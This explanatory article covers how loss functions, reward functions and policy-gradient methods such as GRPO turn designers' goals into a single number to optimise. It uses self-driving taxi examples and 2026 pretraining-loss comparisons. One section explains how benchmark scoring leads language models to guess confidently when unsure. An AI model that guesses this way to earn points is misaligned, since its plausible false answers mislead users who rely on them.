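# Why AI systems need a quantitative objective: loss functions, reward functions and what a single number leaves out

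## Goals, metrics and objective functions

An objective function is a rule that assigns a single number to each candidate version of a system, so that a procedure can search for the version with the highest or lowest number. Most AI systems now in use, from spam filters to chatbots that write software, are built by this kind of search. Their designers specify how to score behaviour, and a computer adjusts the system to improve the score. The designers' actual goals, such as helpful answers or safe roads, are usually much harder to put into a number than the things they score. This raises the questions of whether such a system needs a number at all, and how well it can behave when the number captures only part of what its designers want.

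### Basic terms

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, such as camera images into steering commands. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, many billions of them in large models. Training changes the parameters in small steps to improve the value of the objective function. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, describe the objective function as an expression whose value is large when the model performs poorly and small when it performs well. Some fields use the opposite sign, so that larger values mean better performance.

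The true goal is what the designers or users actually want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A metric is any rule that assigns a number to an outcome or an output. When people cannot measure the true goal directly, they often use a metric in its place, called a proxy. In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), Hendrycks gives the example of a bureaucracy that counts dead pests when its real task is to manage the pest population. Hendrycks also states that machine learning systems need quantitative, measurable targets to learn, which narrows the kinds of goals that designers can give them.

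The objective goes by different names in different disciplines.

| Field | Usual name | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics, supervised learning | loss | lower |
| Control theory, motion planning | cost | lower |
| Reinforcement learning | reward, added up into a return | higher |
| Economics, utility theory | utility | higher |
| Evolutionary algorithms | fitness | higher |

Objective, loss and reward functions all give a numerical score, and multiplying a loss by −1 makes it a reward. They can differ in what they score. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) distinguish the score G of one course of events, such as a car trip, from the score J of a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. J is the average of G over the trips that the policy would produce, weighted by probability: J(π) = E[G(τ)], where π is the policy, τ a trip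 and E the average. A reward scores one step of the trip, and in the simplest case the rewards along the trip add up to G.

### From a wish to a formula

Suppose a company wants an autonomous taxi that is safe, punctual and energy-efficient. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig give a longer list of aims for such a taxi that includes passenger comfort, obeying traffic law, wear on the vehicle, disturbance to other drivers and profit, and they note that some of these aims conflict. Knox and colleagues would add the interests of cyclists, of whoever maintains the roads, and of the climate. The company can leave out all of these considerations without deciding against any of them, because it only has to settle on its original three.

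The company then has to choose something to count for each adjective. For safety it might count collisions, but that gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a dead pedestrian and leaves out near misses. It also leaves out the fright of a passenger whose car brakes later than they would like, an experience that Knox and colleagues discuss because a collision count would miss it. For punctuality the company might count minutes late at the destination, which leaves out why the passenger is travelling. A late arrival at the drug store matters more to someone who urgently needs medicine than to someone who wants a snack. Energy use seems easiest to measure, since the battery has a meter, but kilowatt-hours leave out whether the electricity came from coal or wind.

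A measure can look reasonable until an example reveals its flaw. Knox and colleagues tried measuring a car's progress as the share of its route covered. On that measure, a taxi that always stops exactly halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the others before setting off. They strongly prefer the second taxi, as most passengers presumably would.

The last step is to combine the counts. With weights chosen purely for illustration, the company might write:

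score of a trip = −(10,000 × collisions + 2 × minutes late + 1 × kilowatt-hours)

*Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a reward function with five weighted terms. The collision term is −1 for any collision and 0 otherwise, and has a weight of 10,000. The speed term compares the car's speed with a nominal speed and has a weight of 5. A separate term covers energy efficiency. The weights came from engineering insight and tuning in simulation.

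Adding up the terms settles questions that the wish left open. In the company's formula, saving five minutes is worth 10 points, so a manoeuvre that saves five minutes improves the average score as long as it adds less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. Probably nobody at the company chose that threshold. The formula also treats the thirtieth minute of lateness as no worse than the first, though the thirtieth may be the one that makes the passenger miss a flight. Its weights are also the same everywhere, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

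The company loses more information when it averages over trips to compare policies. A taxi that is five minutes late for every passenger has the same average delay as one that is on time for eleven trips and an hour late for the twelfth. Russell and Norvig raise the same problem with two vacuum cleaners that perform equally well on average, one that does a mediocre job all the time and one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. They leave the reader to decide which is better.

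### Why a ranking can become a number

There is a general argument that a number is always available, at least in simple cases. Suppose a planner must be able to pick the best trip from any finite list. It must be able to compare any two trips, since the list might contain only those two. Its comparisons must also never run in a circle, because a circle has no best member. Economists call a ranking complete if it covers every pair, and transitive if x is at least as good as z whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z.

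Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove that any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options can be represented by numbers. Their proof assigns 1 to the worst option, or to all the worst options if several tie, then 2 to the worst of what remains, and so on. Any finite set with such a ranking has a worst member, so each round numbers at least one option and the process ends. One option then has a higher number than another exactly when it ranks higher.

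Both conditions can fail in the taxi example. If the company calls one route better than another only when it is at least as good on every aim, it cannot rank a safer but slower route against a faster but riskier one. Comparing routes by a majority of the aims solves this problem but can make the ranking circular. Suppose three routes rank A, B, C from best to worst on safety, B, C, A on punctuality, and C, A, B on energy use. A then beats B on two of the three aims, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no set of numbers assigned to the routes can reproduce the ranking.

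People's own preferences are often inconsistent too. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a questionnaire that asked for all 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. Of roughly 1,300 responses, only 15% contained no violation of transitivity. A quarter of the participants were inconsistent over three packages, two of which were the same package with its features in a different order. So the argument applies to a ranking that somebody has already made consistent, and a true goal that nobody has written down may well not meet that condition.

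When there are infinitely many options, it may be impossible to represent a consistent ranking by giving each option a number. Osborne and Rubinstein's example is strict priority between two continuous scales. Such a ranking might put any gain in safety, however small, above any gain in punctuality. If each scale has finitely many grades, numbers can represent the ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this by numbering all 2,000 seats of a cinema for a visitor who cares first about the row and only then about the column.

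Numbers assigned to options from a ranking show only the order of the options. If one option ranks first, two tie in the middle and one comes last, then 5, −1, −1 and −17 represent the ranking just as well as 3, 2, 2 and 1. Any transformation that keeps larger numbers larger also works. Order is enough to pick the best option from a list of certain outcomes, but not to compare options by their averages.

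If the company's formula counts a passenger who never arrives as 120 minutes late, a punctual trip that uses 6 kilowatt-hours scores −6, a taxi that stays parked scores −240, and one that crashes halfway, having used 3 kilowatt-hours, scores −10,243. This order is sensible. If each trip has a probability q of a crash, driving has a better average score than staying parked when −6(1 − q) − 10,243q is greater than −240, which holds for any q below about 1 in 44. Raising the collision weight to a million keeps the order the same but lowers the limit to about 1 in 4,300. The acceptable risk depends on the distances between the scores, and a ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't include those distances. They can be derived from preferences over gambles if those preferences satisfy the further rationality axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

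Knox and colleagues made this kind of comparison with published reward functions for driving. They examined ten papers closely, and nine allowed the calculation, including one about a racing video game. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that stays parked. The other two ranked these outcomes correctly but set the crash penalty far too low. None of the nine required safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

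Averages over examples also depend on the distances between values, not only on their order. Suppose two models predict arrival times for two trips. Model A is exactly right on one trip and three minutes off on the other, while model B is two minutes off on both. A has the lower total error (3 against 4), but B has the lower total squared error (8 against 9). Squaring changes which model wins even though it preserves the order of the individual errors.

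### Where no number is necessary

The ordering argument shows that a numerical objective can exist, but not that a system must use one. A search that repeatedly keeps the better of two candidates needs only comparisons. Neural networks, however, mostly learn by following the gradient (the slopes of the objective with respect to each parameter), and computing the gradient requires a numerical objective.

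Many AI systems work without such training. An engineer can write condition–action rules, such as braking whenever the car in front brakes. Russell and Norvig call a program built on such rules a simple reflex agent, and it does not score anything. Theorem provers use logical inference, and although many of them use scores to decide which step to try next, a proof succeeds if it is valid. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) mentions verifying chip designs and applying tax rules among the everyday uses of logic-based systems. The introduction to the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* contrasts learning with a hand-written shopping platform, which follows the same business logic until its developers change it, however much experience accumulates.

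The claim that AI systems require a quantitative objective therefore applies to systems that learn or plan by optimisation. These systems follow what Russell calls the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Some planning needs only a yes-or-no goal, such as reaching the station. But many routes reach the station, and some are quicker or safer than others. When a quicker route is less safe, a yes-or-no goal gives a planner no way to weigh speed against safety.

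Learning from demonstrations normally still involves lowering a number, the mismatch between the model's actions and the human's. A self-driving taxi, for example, can learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. Rudner and Toner present this as a way around the specification problem, since nobody has to define good driving. But the company has replaced an objective about driving well with one about resembling human drivers.

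A finished AI system need not contain the number used to train or judge it. A trained network can turn camera images into steering commands without computing its reward. Russell and Norvig call the external standard for judging an agent a performance measure, and a copy of that standard inside the agent a utility function. Their vacuum-cleaner program consists of three if-then rules and has no utility function, yet under suitable assumptions no other program would score better on the performance measure. Engineers who write rules by hand still need some such measure to know whether their rules are any good.

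### The number in training, the number in the report, and the worth to people

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Learning*, describe machine learning as indirect because people lower a cost J in the hope of improving a different performance measure P, which they define on separate test data. In pure optimisation, lowering J is the whole aim. Part of the difference between J and P comes from sampling. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, plots the error on a training sample beside the error over all cases, and the two curves reach their lowest points in different places.

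The two numbers can also measure different things. The taxi company trains on its formula, but if it tests cars in California, the state requires it to report miles per disengagement, the distance driven for each time the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that this figure covers two of the eight attributes of driving they list and doesn't account for how difficult the roads were. Since takeovers often prevent crashes, a nervous safety driver can make the car look worse on miles per disengagement and better on miles per collision. Reporting the training score too helps readers tell whether a car that crashed often did so because the training failed or because the reward penalized crashes too little.

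A language model's training objective can also serve as a reported metric. Developers train base models to lower cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes using the same loss to compare models from different developers. OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, has published this loss for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of its own code that was kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is strong evidence that the models have become better at prediction, but how much that helps a programmer or a patient depends on what they use the model for.

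There is often no way to measure the third quantity, the worth of the result to people. Russell argues that a system's success should be measured by the real-world consequences of deploying it, and that accurate predictions and decisions are not enough. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure the fit between a driving objective and the interests of the people it affects, and found none. As far as they could tell, designers train a policy, watch it drive, and judge for themselves whether the objective was good.

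## How a loss function trains a supervised model

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that pair an input with a correct answer, called a label. Suppose the taxi company wants a network that takes a camera image and decides whether the object ahead is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a traffic cone. The company pays people to label several thousand images, and it has to choose a loss function.

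### One training step

For a given image, the network computes one score per class, say 1.95, 0.69 and 0. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Here the probabilities are 0.7 for pedestrian, 0.2 for cyclist and 0.1 for cone.

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for a single image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class:

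ℓ = −ln p(correct class)

The loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36, if the object is a pedestrian, and −ln 0.1, or 2.30, if it is a cone. A probability of 1 on the correct class would give a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The formula uses only the probability of the correct class, so when the object is a cone, the loss is the same whether the network gave a higher probability to pedestrian or to cyclist.

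The next step is to find out how the loss would change if each score changed slightly. Written in terms of the scores z, the loss is

ℓ = −z(correct) + ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃)

The slope of the second term with respect to a class's score is that class's probability. The first term subtracts 1 from the slope for the correct class. The gradient at the output is therefore the prediction minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the correct class is pedestrian, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and if it is cone, the gradient is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). The correction is larger when the network assigns more probability to the wrong classes.

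If training could subtract that second gradient directly from the scores, the probability of a cone would rise from 0.1 to 0.32 and the loss would fall from 2.30 to 1.12. But the scores depend on the network's parameters, so those are what has to change. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus, to find the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter. Each parameter then moves a little way against its slope:

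new θ = old θ − η × gradient

Here θ stands for the parameters and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A single image is a poor guide to the others, so in practice the computer averages the loss over a batch of perhaps a few hundred images before each update. The average over the whole training set is the empirical risk:

R(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

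where f is the network with parameters θ, the x's are the n images and the y's are their labels. If the computer draws each batch at random, the batch gradient equals the gradient of the empirical risk on average. The empirical risk leaves out all the images that the taxis have yet to meet.

### Why the errors go into one number

Testing changes to billions of parameters one at a time would take far too long. The loss is a single number, and its gradient gives its slope with respect to every parameter at once. For a small enough step, moving the parameters against the gradient lowers the loss more than moving them the same distance in any other direction.

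The gradient of a loss summed over many examples is the sum of the examples' gradients, so thousands of chips can each process a few images, and the training program can add their results. Adding gradients also gives a sensible compromise when labels conflict. Suppose ten blurry images look identical to the network, and seven are labelled pedestrian, two cyclist and one cone. The average gradient at the output is the network's prediction minus (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies.

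Two separate losses have two gradients. In a network with only two parameters, the gradient of the first loss might be (2, 1) and that of the second (−1, 1). A small step against the first gradient would then raise the second loss, and a small step against the second would raise the first. Lowering only the second parameter would still reduce both. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, no small step along either would reduce both losses, and training would require a decision about which loss matters more. Methods that descend on several losses at once also need a rule for choosing the step.

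Averaging the losses applies a rule for weighing errors on different images against each other, even if nobody has thought about that rule. A loss of 2.30 on one image counts as much as a loss of 0.23 on each of ten images. The company may consider the single large error worse, particularly if that image shows a child.

### The loss decides what the best answer is

Different loss functions can lead to different predictions from the same data. Suppose a taxi was 1, 1 and 10 minutes late on its last three trips, and the company wants to predict the delay on the next trip with a single number.

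If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 4, because the slope of the total squared error is zero where the deviations above and below the prediction cancel out. Predicting 4 gives a total squared error of 9 + 9 + 36 = 54, while predicting 1 gives 81. If the loss is the absolute error, the best prediction is the median, 1, because raising it slightly adds to the error on two trips and reduces it on only one. Predicting 1 gives a total absolute error of 9, while predicting 4 gives 12.

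The best prediction depends on how it will be used. Someone budgeting for drivers' overtime needs the mean, because three trips at 4 minutes give the right total. A passenger who asks how late the taxi usually is would be better served by the median. For a passenger with a train to catch, underestimating the delay may be three times as bad as overestimating it. If the loss counts each minute of underestimation three times, the best prediction becomes 10 minutes.

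Some classification errors are also worse than others. Suppose failing to brake for a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing. The taxi should then brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1 in 1,001, even if what it has detected is most likely harmless. Ordinary cross-entropy does not weight errors by how bad their consequences are.

The company can add these costs in two ways. It can multiply the loss on every pedestrian image by a large weight, which makes the network less likely to miss a pedestrian but distorts its probabilities. With a weight of 100, an object that has a 1% chance of being a pedestrian would get a predicted probability of about 50%. Or the company can train with the ordinary loss and apply the costs when the taxi decides whether to brake. This keeps the probabilities meaningful and lets the company revise the costs without retraining the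 network. But it requires low probabilities to be accurate, and the network may have seen few examples in that range.

### Why accuracy needs a substitute

The company's managers would probably prefer to know the network's accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly. Accuracy is hard to train on because its slope is zero almost everywhere. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves every image's most likely class unchanged, so the accuracy stays the same. In the earlier example, raising the probability of a cone from 0.1 to 0.32 was progress, but accuracy did not improve because pedestrian was still the most likely class.

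Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error rate. Whenever the network picks the wrong class, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A network with an average loss of 0.1 therefore gets at most about 14% of its images wrong, and the error rate approaches zero as the average loss does.

When the average loss is above zero, it can rank models differently from the number of mistakes. For example, two networks might each sort ten images into two possible classes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 every time, so it makes no mistakes but has an average loss of 0.67. The second gives the correct class 0.99 on nine images and 0.4 on the tenth, so it makes one mistake but has an average loss of only 0.10. Training would favour the second network. The better choice for the company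 depends on whether it wants to use the probabilities or only the top class.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Unlike accuracy, cross-entropy also penalizes a network for reporting a probability that is too high or too low. Suppose the true chance of a pedestrian is 70%. If the network reports 0.7, its expected loss is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61. If it reports 0.9, its expected loss rises to 0.76. Statisticians call cross-entropy a proper scoring rule because no report has a lower expected loss than the true probability.

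Squared error on probabilities, which weather forecasters know as the Brier score, is also proper. Absolute error on probabilities is not proper, though it looks just as reasonable. In the same situation, its expected loss is 0.42 for reporting 0.7, 0.34 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1. A network trained on it would learn to report probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

A proper scoring rule gives the best score to a forecast that matches the true frequencies, but a model with too little data or too few parameters may never learn to produce that forecast. The rule also scores the probabilities themselves, whereas a person using a chatbot normally sees a single answer.

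This difference matters for hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none of them got the title or the year right. They trace such errors partly to the training objective. Suppose a model has learned that a person's birthday follows a certain phrase but has no information about the date. To lower its cross-entropy, it should spread its probability evenly over all 365 days. That forecast is calibrated, but when the model generates text it has to pick one date, and it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

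Kalai and colleagues show that the objectives used in training would lead a language model to make false statements even if every training document were correct. They estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their argument doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on any particular kind of neural network.

Later in training, developers could still teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual way of scoring tests discourages this. On many benchmarks, a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. For example, a model might be able to answer 60 questions on a 100-question test and have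 a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It would score 60 if it abstained on the other 40 and about 70 if it guessed.

Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions announce. Answering now has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, each error costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, and one that is 80% sure would expect to gain 0.2. On the 100-question test, the guesser's expected score drops to −20 and the model that abstains keeps its 60.

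The calculation is sound, but it shows only which behaviour earns the most points. A model can learn to guess for other reasons, and a model that misjudges its confidence will still answer when it should abstain. Someone also has to choose the threshold for each use, because a person brainstorming café names may be happy with guesses that would be dangerous in an answer about drug doses.

### Next-token loss

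Supervised learning needs labels, and paying people to write them is expensive. Language models avoid most of this cost in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of their training, because the labels come from the text itself. The training program splits a document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over all the tokens.

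This is the same cross-entropy as in the image classifier, with many thousands of possible tokens in place of three classes. Researchers also call it log-perplexity, because raising e to the power of the loss gives the model's perplexity. The loss also measures how well the model can compress text. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a program can use a model's predictions to store a text without losing any of it, and that better predictions make the file smaller. For this reason, Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor.

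Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next word of existing documents, which is only a proxy for what people want from a chatbot. The hope is that a model has to learn grammar, facts and some reasoning to predict text well. In support of this, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared publicly available models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as compression improved. Raschka points out that the loss does not measure success on tasks, but is struck by how well it still matches the performance that people perceive.

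OpenAI's published losses show how the proxy changed over several years. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 on the company's held-out code, which means it typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, or about 47%. Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to these losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it.

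People disagree about what caused the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the steep part of the curve is catching up, and extending the line far into the future would be a mistake.

Some of the change could also come from how it was measured. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise without the model getting worse. OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small. However, a tokenizer change in 2024 could not explain a break in 2026, and Mowshowitz doubts that the shape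 of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

### How well the loss tracks ability

According to Mowshowitz, the same data show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Few users would say the models had barely improved in that time. Most of the gains came from later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what it does instead of for predicting text.

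In December 2026, Anthropic responded to OpenAI by publishing the losses of its own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), report the figures.

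| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies' loss values are not comparable, because each uses its own data and units. Within each company, large drops in loss go with large gains in ability. But GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, and their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a worse score. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

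*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimated the size of this effect using 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula based on the base model's loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their capability scores. Among models with equal loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. The uncertainty range for that fraction is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Measuring loss separately on web text, code and a mixture of other material made little difference to the result. This weakens the objection that OpenAI's figures look good mainly because newer models train on more code.

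The size of the gap matters because Pachocki has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If Ivanov's estimate holds for closed models, a limit on loss alone could at most halve the speed of progress.

A cap would also give developers a reason to report a high loss, which is much easier than achieving a low one. 机器之心 summarises Kaplan's examples, which include changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining and testing on text in an unfamiliar format. Either can make the loss look worse without harming the finished product, and customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, but could be arbitrarily capable at everything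 else.

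## How a reward signal trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the consequences of its own actions. The system, called the agent, observes its situation and chooses an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, along with its next observation, and the loop repeats. A self-driving taxi might repeat this loop ten times a second, with camera images as observations and steering and braking commands as actions. The company writes the program that computes the reward, which might be −10,000 for a collision. A complete sequence of these steps, such as one trip, is called an episode.

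### Return and discounting

A good action can have a bad reward at first, as when a taxi makes a detour around a traffic jam. Training therefore tries to raise the return, which adds up the rewards over time:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, the return is a plain sum, which works for trips that end. If the taxi drives indefinitely, that sum can be infinite. With γ below 1, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for a γ of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

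Engineers often choose the discount factor γ because it makes training work well, but it is also part of the objective. Suppose each step lasts one second, and a manoeuvre gains 20 points now but is certain to cause a crash 60 seconds later, with a penalty of 10,000 points. With a γ of 0.99, the penalty counts as about 5,500 points now. With a γ of 0.9, it counts as only 18, so the gain outweighs the crash.

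### What the agent does not learn from a reward

A reward indicates only how well an agent's chosen action turned out, whereas a label gives a supervised model the right answer whatever it predicted. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) isolates this difference with a standard test in which a network recognises handwritten digits. The network receives feedback only on whether its answer was right. If it wrongly answers 7, the feedback doesn't show which of the other nine digits was correct.

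An agent's choices also determine what data it gets. A taxi that never tries a side street gets no reward data for it, so training has to keep some randomness in the policy. The reward may also come long after the action that earned it.

The reward doesn't need a slope. Osband's reward is accuracy on one image, which would be hard to use as a loss. It works as a reward because the network picks its answer at random according to its probabilities, so its average accuracy changes smoothly as those probabilities change.

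### The policy gradient

The simplest case has a single decision. If π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, and r(a) is the reward for that action, the average reward is

J = Σ π(a) r(a)

where the sum runs over all actions. The parameters affect J only through the probabilities, so its gradient is

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

Computing this sum directly would require the reward of every action, including those the agent did not try. But the chain rule gives ∇ln π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), so π(a) ∇ln π(a) can replace ∇π(a):

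∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ln π(a)

This is an average over the actions the policy chooses. The training program can estimate it by letting the agent act, multiplying the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability by the reward, and averaging over many attempts. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so it can come from a collision sensor, a compiler or a person pressing a button.

Most methods first subtract a baseline b, a guess at the reward the agent would normally get:

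new θ = old θ + η × (r − b) × ∇ln π(a)

The difference r − b is the advantage. If it is positive, the action becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The step has the same form as a step on cross-entropy loss, except that the action the agent chose replaces the label and the advantage multiplies the step.

The baseline b doesn't change the average gradient as long as b doesn't depend on the action. Its contribution is b × Σ π(a) ∇ln π(a), which equals b × ∇Σ π(a). This is zero because the probabilities π(a) always sum to 1.

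The baseline reduces noise in the updates. Suppose a taxi takes each of two routes half the time, earning 10 points on the slow route and 11 on the fast one. Without a baseline, the update to the slow route's score is +5 when the taxi takes the slow route and −5.5 when it takes the fast one. The average, −0.25, is correct, but estimating it takes many trips. With a baseline of 10.5, the update is −0.25 on every trip.

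In a longer episode, the return from each action onwards replaces the single reward. The environment's probabilities, such as the chance that a light turns red, do not depend on the policy's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient. The agent can therefore learn without a model of traffic.

Even with unlimited data, this method weights examples differently from supervised training. If a network gives the correct digit a probability p, its average reward is p, and the gradient of p is p × ∇ln p. The cross-entropy gradient has no factor of p, so an image that the network gets right 1% of the time has a hundredth of the influence it would have with a label. Osband proposes giving more weight to unlikely successes and less to unlikely failures, and on the digits this closed about half of the gap to supervised training.

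### Comparing answers in a group

For a language model, the action can be a whole answer. Its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, as Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, write out. Older methods usually trained a second large network to predict the return and used that prediction as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, avoids this expense. It has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers:

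advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4, or about 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the right answer more likely and the other three less likely.

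If the four answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. This is true even if one right answer contains a careful proof and another is a lucky guess.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update on one question is

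g = σ × (s₊ − s₋)

where σ is the group's standard deviation, and s₊ and s₋ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. In the example, σ is 0.43, and it would reach its maximum of 0.5 if two of the four answers were right. Strictly speaking, the group mean breaks the rule that a baseline may not depend on the action, because each answer affects its own group's mean. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the mean only shrinks the average update by a constant factor, which a larger learning rate can offset.

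Groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong are common. If each answer has probability p of being right, a group of G answers has probability p^G + (1 − p)^G of being one of these. When the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the probability for a group of eight is 66%. Bay and Yearick calculated the rate for 215,608 maths problems with known success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give the model nothing to learn from. A variant called DAPO discards these groups and samples others in their place.

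Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. With large groups, GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate p. The slope of this function is 2 when p is 50% and about 4.6 when p is 5% or 95%, so a small gain on a very hard or very easy problem counts more than twice as much as the same gain on a middling one. On the same collection of maths problems, the division raised the share of the gradient that came from extreme problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, raises the average success rate itself. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 simplified problems, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. Whether that improvement justifies the extra weight on nearly solved problems depends on what the developers want.

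Every token of an answer receives the same advantage, as *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) states. If the right answer in the example contains a mistaken calculation that the model later corrects, the tokens of the mistake also get 1.73. If a wrong answer has nine sound steps and then a mistaken one, the tokens of the sound steps also get −0.58. Over many answers these errors in assigning credit can average out, since sound steps should appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

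GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages over answers, so it penalizes each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token one. When the model answers wrongly, training therefore favors longer answers.

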